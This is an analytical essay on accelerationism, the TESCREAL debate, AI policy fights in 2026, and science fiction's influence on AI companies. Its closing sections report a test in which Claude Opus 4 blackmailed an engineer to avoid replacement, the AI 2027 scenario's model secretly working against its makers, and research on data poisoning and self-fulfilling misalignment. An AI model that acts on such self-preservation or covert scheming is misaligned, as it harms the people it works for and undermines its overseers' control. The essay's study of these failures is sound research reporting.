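Noys, a critic of accelerationism, thinks the left accelerationists were right to question their fellow leftists' fear of technology but replaced it with an equally uncritical love of technology. By 2025 he could find very few of them remaining. Land, accelerationism's best-known champion, had likewise already remarked that the left version had turned back into traditional socialism.

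Meanwhile, neo-Nazis adopted the word "accelerationism" for a plan to cause social collapse through terrorism. In 2024 the head of Australia's security agency named accelerationists as a threat. vincentl3 argues in *The No-Human Future* that these extremists and the technological optimists of Silicon Valley have both misunderstood accelerationism.

### Effective accelerationism

In 2022 two anonymous Twitter users, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, began promoting effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose name mocks effective altruism. In 2023 *Forbes* identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The name of his new company, Extropic, recalls the Extropians, who had also preferred markets to governments.

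Verdon and Bayeslord wanted to ground their politics in thermodynamics, and they drew on the physicist Jeremy England's work on the origin of life. In 2013 England derived a rule for any change that happens more easily than its reversal, such as one bacterium becoming two. With entropy measured in natural units, it is:

heat released ÷ temperature + change in internal entropy ≥ ln(chance of the change ÷ chance of its reversal)

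If the change is a million times likelier than its reversal, the left side must be at least 13.8. Anything that grows quickly and doesn't easily fall apart must therefore produce entropy, usually by giving off heat. The e/acc founders concluded from work of this kind that the universe favours whatever captures and uses the most energy. They argued that intelligent civilisations are good at this, so people should build more intelligence and spread it to the stars.

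England's rule sets a minimum amount of energy that growth must dissipate. It gives no reason to think that matter tends to dissipate energy in this way, and even less reason to think that people ought to. For example, a forest fire releases energy much faster than a forest does, but that doesn't mean people should start one.

Their economic argument is better, and it does not depend on any belief about the will of the universe. They argue, much as Friedrich Hayek did, that no regulator knows enough to steer technology and that competition finds mistakes sooner. They also fear that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of a few companies and governments, who might be more dangerous than the machines.

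The investor Marc Andreessen made the movement respectable in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". His list of enemies included existential risk, sustainability and tech ethics, so he rejected both AI safety and AI ethics. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths, and called those deaths a form of murder. A month later, accelerationists treated the OpenAI board crisis as proof of what effective altruists do with power.

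An effective altruist could use this claim in a calculation. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million deaths, or 0.375 per cent of the eight billion people alive. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent might easily believe that a year of safety work would do this, but someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent could not, because the whole risk is smaller than the reduction required. So even if both movements accept that delay kills people, their estimates of the risk can lead them to different conclusions about whether to delay.

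Both e/acc and Andreessen borrowed from Land. An early statement of e/acc gave its goal as the "technocapital singularity", a phrase from the opening of Land's "Meltdown". Andreessen credited Land with the idea of a "techno-capital machine" and has called Land his favourite philosopher. The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’* notes that Andreessen also lists Land as a "patron saint". But his manifesto lists dozens of others, including Hayek, Stewart Brand and Douglas Engelbart.

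Andreessen left out Land's conclusion. He insisted that the techno-capital machine "works for us", while Land thinks it works for nobody and will eventually discard its hosts. Verdon and Bayeslord are closer to Land, since they profess no special loyalty to biological life. But they want consciousness to flourish in whatever replaces it, whereas the process Land describes has no aim except to grow. Neither they nor Andreessen included his computer-run city-states in their programmes.

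Land's admirers heard the darker version of accelerationism in early 2026, when about a hundred people came to see him at a mansion in San Francisco. Many of those who later sat with him round a fire pit said they worked for AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The musician Grimes told him she felt an urge "to make it stop and see beauty more". Land predicted that AI would persuade her that "technology eating the universe is more beautiful". The evening is good evidence that people who build AI are curious about Land, but the reporter who covered it found them unsure of what they were building, and nobody there attributed a decision at work to his books.

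### The dispute over pace in 2026

In an open letter published on 28 July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They had in mind something like Land's loop or I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. Measurements have since begun to show the loop. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because Anthropic was using AI in its own research.

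Dario Amodei of Anthropic moved towards the letter's position in stages. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, quotes him as saying in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. In September he called for a slowdown and was backed by Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman, who had once posted "You cannot out-accelerate me." In November, in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testers and government power to block dangerous training. He also proposed making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

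With a 90-day wait in every round, the gaps between rounds could not keep shrinking as they do in Land's list. Ten rounds would take nearly two and a half years, however clever the machines became.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was writing rules to suit itself. Large companies can afford inspectors more easily than small ones. But the waiting period would be hardest on whichever company had the strongest model, so self-interest alone would be an odd reason for a leading company to request it.

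Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, and Representative Greg Casar went much further that September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on the day the bill appeared, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. Opposition to the industry has crossed party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both oppose new data centres.

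Schmer-Galunder writes that people who expect doom and people who want acceleration both regard AGI as inevitable. That is true of Land, but it is hard to reconcile with a bill to forbid AGI or with Eliezer Yudkowsky's campaign for a worldwide halt.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, has a socialist sponsor, but its technical vocabulary comes from writers on superintelligence. It would ban systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across many domains, or that could carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". Nick Bostrom similarly defined superintelligence by comparing cognitive performance with that of humans across domains. The bill would also ban systems that can subvert shutdown commands, a worry Stephen Omohundro raised in 2008. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill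 mentions "recursive self-improvement" once, without defining it, and lists six "precursor" traits, including the capacity to automate AI research or "greatly accelerate" it.

The exact route is harder to establish. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, mentions that members of both houses of Congress had asked the institute for legislative proposals, but does not name them. MIRI's own definition of superintelligence is also much stricter than the bill's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) requires a system to be smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, while the bill only requires it to match them at a broad range of tasks. A closer source may be a Senate bill from 2025. LegisLetter's summary of it, *S. 2938*, already refers to systems that "match or exceed human cognition".

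Reason objects that the bill's threshold is so low that it would make existing products illegal, since the sponsors' own press release describes today's models as able to automate research. Sanders and Casar may not mind, since they want a pause anyway, but a ban on superintelligence that also covers AI office assistants will be hard to defend. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone.

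The sponsors use the left's vocabulary to assign blame. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, they promise to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Sanders took up the older socialist question of who owns the machines in a separate bill in June. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) explains that this bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies for a public fund, which Sanders valued at $7 trillion and which could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Paying $1,000 each to about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or roughly 5 per cent of the fund. The payments would therefore depend on the companies continuing to prosper, which would give the public a financial reason to oppose the pause.

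## The TESCREAL argument and its critics

For a while in 2023, Marc Andreessen, the investor who wrote "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", called himself a "TESCREAList" on his Twitter profile. Two critics of people like him had coined the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* traced both AI enthusiasts and people who expect AI to kill everyone to this same group of movements.

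Émile Torres is a philosopher and a former longtermist. Torres made up the acronym while writing a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, because early drafts were so full of words like "singularitarianism" that they were almost unreadable. The paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of an online journal. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, lists its materials as the writings of leading figures, journalism about who paid for what, and histories of eugenics. Gebru and Torres make five main claims:

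1. The seven movements share members, money and ideas.
2. They descend from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics.
3. This heritage drives the race to build AGI.
4. The race is already harming people, especially marginalised groups.
5. Researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead.

A reader could accept the last claim and reject the second, so each one needs its own test.

### Members and money

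The first claim is well documented for some pairs of movements. The Extropians called themselves transhumanists, and one of them coined "singularitarian" in 1991. Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to their mailing list, co-founded an institute named after the Singularity and later started LessWrong. Effective altruism and longtermism share leaders such as William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Torres adds in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym* that the Centre for Effective Altruism shared offices with Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord had worked before effective altruism existed. Open Philanthropy's grants to Yudkowsky's institute connect effective altruism with the rationalists.

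Cosmism fits the TESCREAL grouping least well. The original cosmists were Russians of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Nikolai Fedorov hoped science would bring back everyone who had ever died, and the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky wanted people to settle space. Gebru and Torres mean a modern version, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010). Goertzel expected people to merge with machines, spread to the stars and eventually take up "spacetime engineering". He links cosmism to the other movements, since he worked at Yudkowsky's institute and popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", which his former employee Shane Legg had suggested. But he is the only cosmist named in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, an illustrated guide to the paper.

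The seven movements form 21 possible pairs, but the best-documented links are mostly between neighbours in a chain. These links are good evidence that ideas could travel along the chain, but weaker evidence that people at opposite ends share the same beliefs. Torres argues that a transhumanist probably believes in the Singularity, that someone who believes in the Singularity probably expects digital beings to colonise the universe, and that anyone who expects this probably wants superintelligence to bring it about. If "probably" means 80 per cent at each step, about 51 per cent of transhumanists (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) would hold all three views.

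Nobody seems to have good figures on how many people in the technology industry are transhumanists. Torres writes that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is one, while a LessWrong reader guessed that fewer than 20 per cent of technology employees are, but neither cites a survey.

Some of the financial links are also less direct than they look. Globaia lists $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy beside the name of xAI, Elon Musk's company, but the money went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

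### Julian Huxley and eugenics

Francis Galton, an English scientist, coined "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock. Eugenicists wanted "fit" people to have more children and "unfit" people to have fewer, or none. California sterilised more than 20,000 people under a law it repealed only in 1979. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave of eugenics. They date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic technology made it conceivable to improve people within a single generation, and consider the TESCREAL movements an example of it.

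The main link between the two waves is Julian Huxley, a British biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. The magazine Seen & Unseen calls him transhumanism's intellectual father and quotes his 1962 warning that civilisation was "becoming dysgenic", meaning that people with worse genes were having more children.

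More, who founded the Extropians, writes that he was the first to define and explain transhumanism as a philosophy. His claim is reasonable, because the fact that he and Huxley both used the word "transhumanism" does not show that More got his programme from Huxley. But Bostrom included Huxley in his 2005 history of transhumanist thought, so at least one leading transhumanist has accepted Huxley as a forerunner.

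Transhumanists also answer that they want to give people more choices, whereas eugenicists took choices away. This is a large moral difference, but free choices can still combine to harm others. If nearly all parents chose to avoid having deaf children, the remaining deaf people might find fewer schools and interpreters.

Gebru and Torres have more recent evidence than Huxley. In 1996 several people on the Extropians' mailing list ranked races by intelligence. Bostrom, then a student, wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He apologised when the message resurfaced in 2023 and called it disgusting. In a 2002 paper he listed "dysgenic pressures" among possible existential risks, though he added that IQ scores had been rising.

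The Centre for Effective Altruism also tested a scoring system for people, PELTIV ("potential expected long-term instrumental value"). According to Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, a candidate with an IQ of 100 lost points, and only an IQ above 120 earned any. People working on AI could score highest, while those working on poverty or climate change scored low. This is disturbing evidence that somebody at the centre thought of ranking people's worth to the movement partly by IQ, but it does not show a wish to control who has children.

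The effective altruist blog post *Against TESCREALISM* replies that the movement's ideas come from MacAskill, Ord and Peter Singer, none of whom is a eugenicist. It adds that 72 per cent of effective altruists place themselves on the left or centre left. Their politics are weak evidence against a link to eugenics, because first-wave eugenics also had left-wing supporters, including the socialist novelist H. G. Wells.

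### The genetic fallacy

*Against TESCREALISM* objects more generally that Gebru and Torres commit the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting an idea because of where it came from without considering the reasons for it. Galton, for example, developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression while studying heredity, and economists now use regression to detect racial discrimination in lending. His motives do not make their results wrong. The blog post's own example is that a man does not become a eugenicist because his great-great-grandfather was one.

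A claim's origins do matter when people have to take it on trust. A tobacco company's statement that cigarettes are safe is poor evidence because the company would have made it whether or not it was true. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on trust, since anyone can examine its steps. Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI depends on trust because he did not calculate it from data, so it is fair to ask whose opinions he hears most often. That question concerns his colleagues and funders rather than Galton.

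History can also suggest where to look for a mistake. Galton's followers ranked people by intelligence, which they treated as a single quantity, and a lot of writing about superintelligence makes a similar assumption about machines. The similarity is a good reason to check the assumption, but only evidence about minds and machines could show that it is false.

*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, by another effective altruist, applies the critics' method to their own claims. It traces their talk of AI as a new religion to theological arguments about Christian ideas of the millennium in the early and middle twentieth century. By the same reasoning, the critics' argument could be dismissed because of its origins.

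### Opponents in one bundle

Yudkowsky wants governments to halt AI development, while Guillaume Verdon, the founder of effective accelerationism, wants companies to speed it up. Torres places both men in the same movement because they share long-term goals. Yudkowsky also wants somebody to build superintelligence eventually, once people know how to give it human values, and both men hope that its descendants will spread across the galaxy and run on the energy of the stars. Torres calls the two outlooks "identical twins" and attributes the quarrel to the narcissism of small differences.

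Ozy Brennan, who also investigated the rationalist cults, agrees with part of this. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan compares Yudkowsky and Andreessen to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant who heard about American politics would mostly notice what the two parties share, such as elections and equality under the law. Both men likewise assume that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange, and an outsider needs to know this to follow their disagreement. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as if they accepted all of them.

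In reply to such complaints, Torres now counts people as TESCREALists only if they want to create a new posthuman species. This rule makes the bundle consistent, but it means that somebody can belong to one of the seven movements without being a TESCREAList, as with effective altruists who only want to buy mosquito nets. The acronym then names the movements that a vision of the future came from.

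People who share a vision of the distant future may also want different things done now. Torres imagines a map of ideologies, six feet by four, on which Yudkowsky and Verdon occupy almost the same spot and Torres and Gebru are more than five feet away. But as Brennan points out, Torres, like Yudkowsky, supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. On a map of current AI policy, Torres would be close to Yudkowsky, and Verdon would be on the other side.

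Brennan's harshest criticism is of Torres's alternative. Torres has called for slowing or halting technological innovation, and Brennan asks what would then happen to premature babies who depend on machines. This is a serious question for Torres, but it does not affect the historical claims.

Left-wing transhumanists James Hughes and Eli Sennesh make a different complaint in "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL", arguing that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore. They made the case again in a 2025 episode of the podcast Bungacast, *Are we living in fast times*, where they also discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism". The word "conspiracy" is unfair to Gebru and Torres's paper, because anyone can look up the people and grants it names. The point about progressive wings is better, since the World Transhumanist Association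 was founded partly as a less libertarian alternative to the Extropians.

### From ideas to machines

Torres challenges doubters to explain the race for superintelligence without mentioning all seven movements. It would be difficult to explain the founding of DeepMind and Anthropic without them, though cosmism needs only a brief mention in connection with Goertzel. But an explanation can mention a movement without giving it much weight. By 1956, a year before Huxley's essay, John McCarthy had already defined his goal of a machine that could do any intellectual task. Microsoft had an ordinary commercial reason to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI. Shared offices in Oxford do not explain very well why the Chinese company DeepSeek is also pursuing AGI, though it may be copying the Americans. The movements probably help explain who started early and what they hoped for, but they explain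 much less about why the race became so large.

Gebru and Torres have solid evidence that AI companies have done harm. In December 2023 the makers of LAION-5B, a set of five billion images for training AI, took it down after a researcher found images of child sexual abuse in it. The head of technology at Lesan, a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages, said investors had walked away because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the large models handled those languages badly. Neither case shows that ideology caused the harm. A company that cared only about profit could also collect images carelessly, and investors often overestimate a market leader.

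Their recommendation rests on an engineering argument. An engineer needs to know what load a bridge must carry in order to test it. A program that detects one crop disease has an equally clear purpose, so its makers can measure how often it fails. Nobody can write such a test for a machine that is supposed to do anything. In 2022 Meta released Galactica, a model it advertised for summarising papers, solving mathematical problems and more. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days because users had made the model produce authoritative-sounding nonsense.

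This argument does not depend on any link to Huxley. It has limits, since a regulator could test a general system separately for each use, just as medical boards license doctors without examining everything else they can do. Work on AGI also does not always take resources from narrower tools. DeepMind, which was founded to build AGI, also made AlphaFold, a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins.

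### The argument in later research

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which came out before Gebru and Torres's paper, presents the dispute fairly neutrally. It describes the seven as "distinct but overlapping communities" and reports the eugenics charge as one that AI ethicists make against alignment researchers, without endorsing it. *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites Gebru and Torres in arguing that researchers should choose more specific goals, a conclusion that requires only the pair's fifth claim.

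Other uses are looser. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes Andreessen's statement that slowing AI down will lead to deaths and interprets it as a "longtermist obligation". But his examples are car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, which endanger people alive now. Someone who gave no weight to the far future could make the same argument, so the label obscures his reasoning. People can also study eugenics and AI without referring to the seven movements. In *Disabling Intelligences*, Quinn (2026) recommends a book on the legacies of eugenics that treats today's AI systems as engines of discrimination.

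The most ambitious recent use of the TESCREAL argument is *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro 2026), which argues that AI safety leaves out harm to Black people and that this is no accident given the intellectual roots Gebru and Torres describe. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They specified in advance which results would count against their argument. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of the total to 6.4 per cent and overtook ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. Harm to people or social groups was mentioned in 11 per cent of safety papers, compared with 78 per cent of ethics papers.

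Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions explain part of this. They told the models to classify most research on social bias as ethics, so a paper about Black users was unlikely to count as safety. Another of their measures doesn't depend on these categories. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

The figures show that the fields are separated, but not why. If eugenic roots explain the silence about race, safety papers should mention race less often than technical papers without those roots. Silva and Oduro coded race only in safety and ethics papers, so they cannot make that comparison. They were surprised to find just 28 safety papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk. Fear of an apocalypse may have brought money and people into AI safety, but most of the field's conference papers are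 about how models work internally, how to attack them and how to train them.

Silva and Oduro also point to studies of AI companies' own precautions, such as filters for toxic language and training meant to make models behave well. Several found that these precautions harmed racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. Because the researchers presented their findings as ethics research, a safety researcher who read only safety papers could miss these problems with safety measures.

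## Science fiction in today's AI companies and models

In June 2018 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he was "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Banks, a Scottish novelist who died in 2013, was a socialist. In *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks*, Carroll takes the post as a sign that Musk missed the point of Banks's books.

### Iain M. Banks's Culture

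Between 1987 and 2012, Banks published ten books set in and around the Culture, a civilisation with no money and hardly any laws. Machines make everything, so people spend their time on games, parties, art and love affairs. Artificial intelligences called Minds run the giant ships and the ring-shaped worlds where billions of people live. A Mind can talk to everyone on board at once while flying the ship. Many pick joke names, such as *Of Course I Still Love You*. The Minds could easily rule people or do without them, but most seem to enjoy their company.

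Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are unusual in science fiction because their people are glad that machines are much cleverer than they are. In a post reproduced on *The Culture Series*, a page about the books, Elon Musk called them "the best envisioning of a mostly positive AI future by far". His company SpaceX lands its rockets on barges named after Culture ships. The Guardian's *The big idea* (2025) traces Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, to the "neural lace" that Banks's characters have in their heads. Language Log's *The future of AI* notes that Musk told a Paris conference in 2024 that AI would probably bring about a future like the Culture.

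In a 1994 essay explaining his economics, Banks allowed that a market might be a decent way to share out resources if it never treated a sentient creature purely as a resource. He thought real markets were too blind for that and preferred a planned economy. The Adam Smith Institute's *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* quotes him saying that he "pretty much" despised American libertarianism, although the institute favours free markets and was defending Musk and Jeff Bezos, who both admire the books.

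A capitalist can consistently want the Culture's abundance and believe that private companies will achieve it first. Marx, too, expected capitalism to build the industry that socialists would inherit. This is a good defence of Musk's barges and brain implants, but not of his calling himself a "utopian anarchist", which is a claim about politics. As Blood Knife points out, the Culture would seek out men like Musk and Bezos and take away their power.

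Other readers dislike the Minds. *Re-examining Iain M. Banks' Culture Novels as Dystopian AI Governance* describes the Culture as a surveillance state that manages people by subtle manipulation. Musk has had a similar fear about real AI. Vice quotes him predicting that a superintelligence might treat people like "a pet labrador if we're lucky". It contrasts him with Mark Zuckerberg, who chose a Culture novel for his book club in 2015 and was much more relaxed about AI. People who like Banks can evidently disagree about what companies should do.

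Zuckerberg's choice was *The Player of Games* (1988), which Dario Amodei also discussed in the 2024 essay he named after Brautigan's poem. In the novel, a champion from the Culture travels to a cruel empire and beats the emperor at the game that decides who rules it. Amodei uses this to illustrate that the Culture's values can win even in a contest designed for the ruthless. He leaves out that an intelligent drone blackmailed the champion into going, after helping him cheat at another game. The reader eventually learns that the drone was working for the Culture.

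### *Her* and the voice called Sky

Sam Altman prefers the film *Her* (2013), in which a lonely man falls in love with Samantha, an operating system that talks to him through an earpiece in the voice of Scarlett Johansson. The man discovers that she is also in love with 641 other people, and then she and all the other operating systems leave. At a conference in September 2023, Altman called the film's idea of how people would use AI "incredibly prophetic".

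On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that could chat, joke and flirt aloud, and Altman posted a single word, "her". A week later Johansson revealed that he had asked her to voice ChatGPT the previous September and that she had refused. He had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. She found one of ChatGPT's voices, Sky, "eerily similar" to her own. OpenAI withdrew Sky but said it was the natural voice of a different actress.

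Documents shown to *The Washington Post* supported OpenAI by showing that it had hired the other actress months before Altman approached Johansson. Researchers at Arizona State University compared Sky with about 600 actresses for the broadcaster NPR. Johansson sounded more like Sky than 98 per cent of them did, though Anne Hathaway and Keri Russell were often closer. The voices were alike, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI copied Johansson's. Altman's post strongly suggests that he wanted people to think of the film.

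### Lepore and Chiang

The American historian Jill Lepore made a more general complaint in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, published in August 2026. Business Standard (2026) quotes her accusing Silicon Valley's billionaires of "reading cautionary tales as instruction manuals". In the Scientific American interview *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, she says they read Robert Heinlein and Isaac Asimov but not Octavia Butler, Ursula Le Guin or Ted Chiang. She recommends E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), about people who live in cells, depend on a machine for everything and die when it breaks down. Schmer-Galunder also thinks Silicon Valley took its stories about itself mostly from mid-twentieth-century English-language science fiction, and suggests Afrofuturism and Indigenous futurism as alternatives.

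Lepore is probably right that the usual reading list is narrow, but neither Banks nor Asimov, who was a liberal, fits her description of it as the work of 1950s libertarians. Her remark about instruction manuals is also hard to prove. Readers often take a device from a story without wanting its plot to come true, as the makers of the first industrial robots did with Asimov. To show that somebody had used a warning as a manual, Lepore would need an example of a person whom a story led to build the thing it warned against.

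She takes her explanation of the robot apocalypse from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. His *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) begins with Musk's example of an AI that is supposed to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang thinks technologists take it seriously because they are already familiar with technology companies, which pursue one goal and ignore the damage. In the passages reprinted in New Savanna's *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022), he argues that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could just as easily be a kindly genie, or a mathematician whose proofs nobody understands. He grants that the fear is "probably genuine", but thinks we can learn more from it about the people who have it than about machines.

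Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted Chiang's comparison between companies and superintelligent AI. Facebook's employees all know that people value their offline friendships, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligence might likewise understand human values without acting on them. But he rejected the inference that the danger must therefore be imaginary. By the same reasoning, he joked, black holes are a projection too, because superstar physicists like Einstein suck up resources that should have gone to the humanities. He also said that Chiang was analysing the wrong people, since Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked out the theory before any tycoon endorsed it. One of his readers added that even Chiang's mathematician might take people apart to build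 itself a bigger brain and prove better theorems.

Alexander is right about the logic, because projection could explain why the idea appealed to executives but can't show whether it is true. His history is a little too simple. Yudkowsky developed his views among the free-market Extropians and then took money from Peter Thiel. I. J. Good is a better example for Alexander's argument, since Good was a British statistician writing in 1965.

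Several commenters thought Alexander had missed the point because Chiang was writing about capitalism and using AI only as an illustration. Chiang's later remarks support them. The University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* quotes him saying that most fears about technology are really fears "about how capitalism will use technology". But in the article it describes, Chiang also makes a claim about machines, that an intelligence explosion is implausible. That claim looks weaker now that AI is speeding up AI research.

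### *AI 2027*

Alexander later helped write *AI 2027*, the best-known recent story about superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025. In 2021 Kokotajlo had posted a year-by-year account of the future up to 2026, which proved accurate enough that people took *AI 2027* seriously.

The group wrote what it expected to happen in the next few months, then what would follow, and continued until it reached an ending. It discarded early drafts and started again. It also ran about 25 exercises in which people played the roles of companies and governments, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more entertaining.

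The result follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models take over more and more of its research. By autumn 2027, the company's Agent-4 model is better at AI research than any person and is secretly working against its makers. The reader then chooses between two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, it slows down and people survive, though a small committee holds enormous power.

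Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. Forecasts written as stories have a known weakness, which is that each added detail makes them easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 per cent. *AI 2027* warned that 2027 was the single most likely year, but that a later date was more likely than not. Unlike the chief executives' essays that Barkett compared, it puts its events in particular months, so anyone can check them.

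AI 2027 overestimated how fast AI would progress in 2025. It predicted that AI agents would solve 85 per cent of a standard set of software problems by the middle of the year, but the best had reached about 75 per cent by August and 81 per cent by November. When the AI Futures Project graded its predictions in early 2026, it found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as predicted.

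The predictions for 2026 have been more accurate. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's research 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before falls between the two, although it measures something slightly different. The scenario also has a model in January 2027 that could break into other companies' servers if it escaped. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face six months before that date. The scenario also predicted that China would merge its main AI companies' research into one national project by mid-2026, but China has shown no public sign of doing so. It is too early to judge the most important prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027.

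AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* quotes the scenario's description of Agent-4, which enjoys getting tasks done and regards any other demand as a nuisance, "like a CEO who wants to make a profit". The comparison illustrates Chiang's argument well, but the paper bases it on how models are trained, not on what chief executives are like. Companies reward models for completing difficult tasks, so training favours whatever motives get tasks completed.

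### Stories of rogue AI in training data

The essay replied to people who thought *AI 2027* might itself do harm. Language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, including novels, film plots, news and warnings about AI. A model that is then asked to act as an AI might continue the pattern and behave like the AIs in that text. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Nick Land's circle at Warwick in the 1990s would have called it a hyperstition.

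The AI Futures Project thought the effect would be small, because companies train models further after this first stage and the later training matters more. It pointed out that Claude does not behave like the Terminator. It also discussed a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model on fake documents reporting that Claude often cheats on tasks. The model did cheat more, but ordinary further training removed most of the effect. One reader of the essay suggested that a model might still fall back on characters in the text from the first stage in situations the later training had not covered.

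Anthropic later gave the same explanation for a well-known failure. In a test described by Fortune (2025), Claude Opus 4 worked for an invented company and learned from emails that another system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour. They concluded that the main problem was that almost all of Claude's safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the test it was acting on its own and could send emails. They think Claude treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that it had partly stepped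 out of the character Anthropic had trained.

The team then tried to change the model's predictions about how AIs behave. They used a language model to write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and trained models on the stories. Many showed an AI in an ordinary difficult conversation and described its reasoning, such as how it set boundaries or dealt with criticism. None was designed around blackmail, but a large collection of them, together with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 per cent to 19 per cent. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvement lasted through later training.

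News reports, such as Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), took this to mean that fiction was to blame. Anthropic's own phrase, quoted in Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", which also covers a lot of journalism and safety research. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude most likely got its expectations from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a model without any. Good stories may help even if bad ones did not cause the problem. Fiction was also not the only remedy. Training on a much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas brought misbehaviour close to zero on a similar group of tests.

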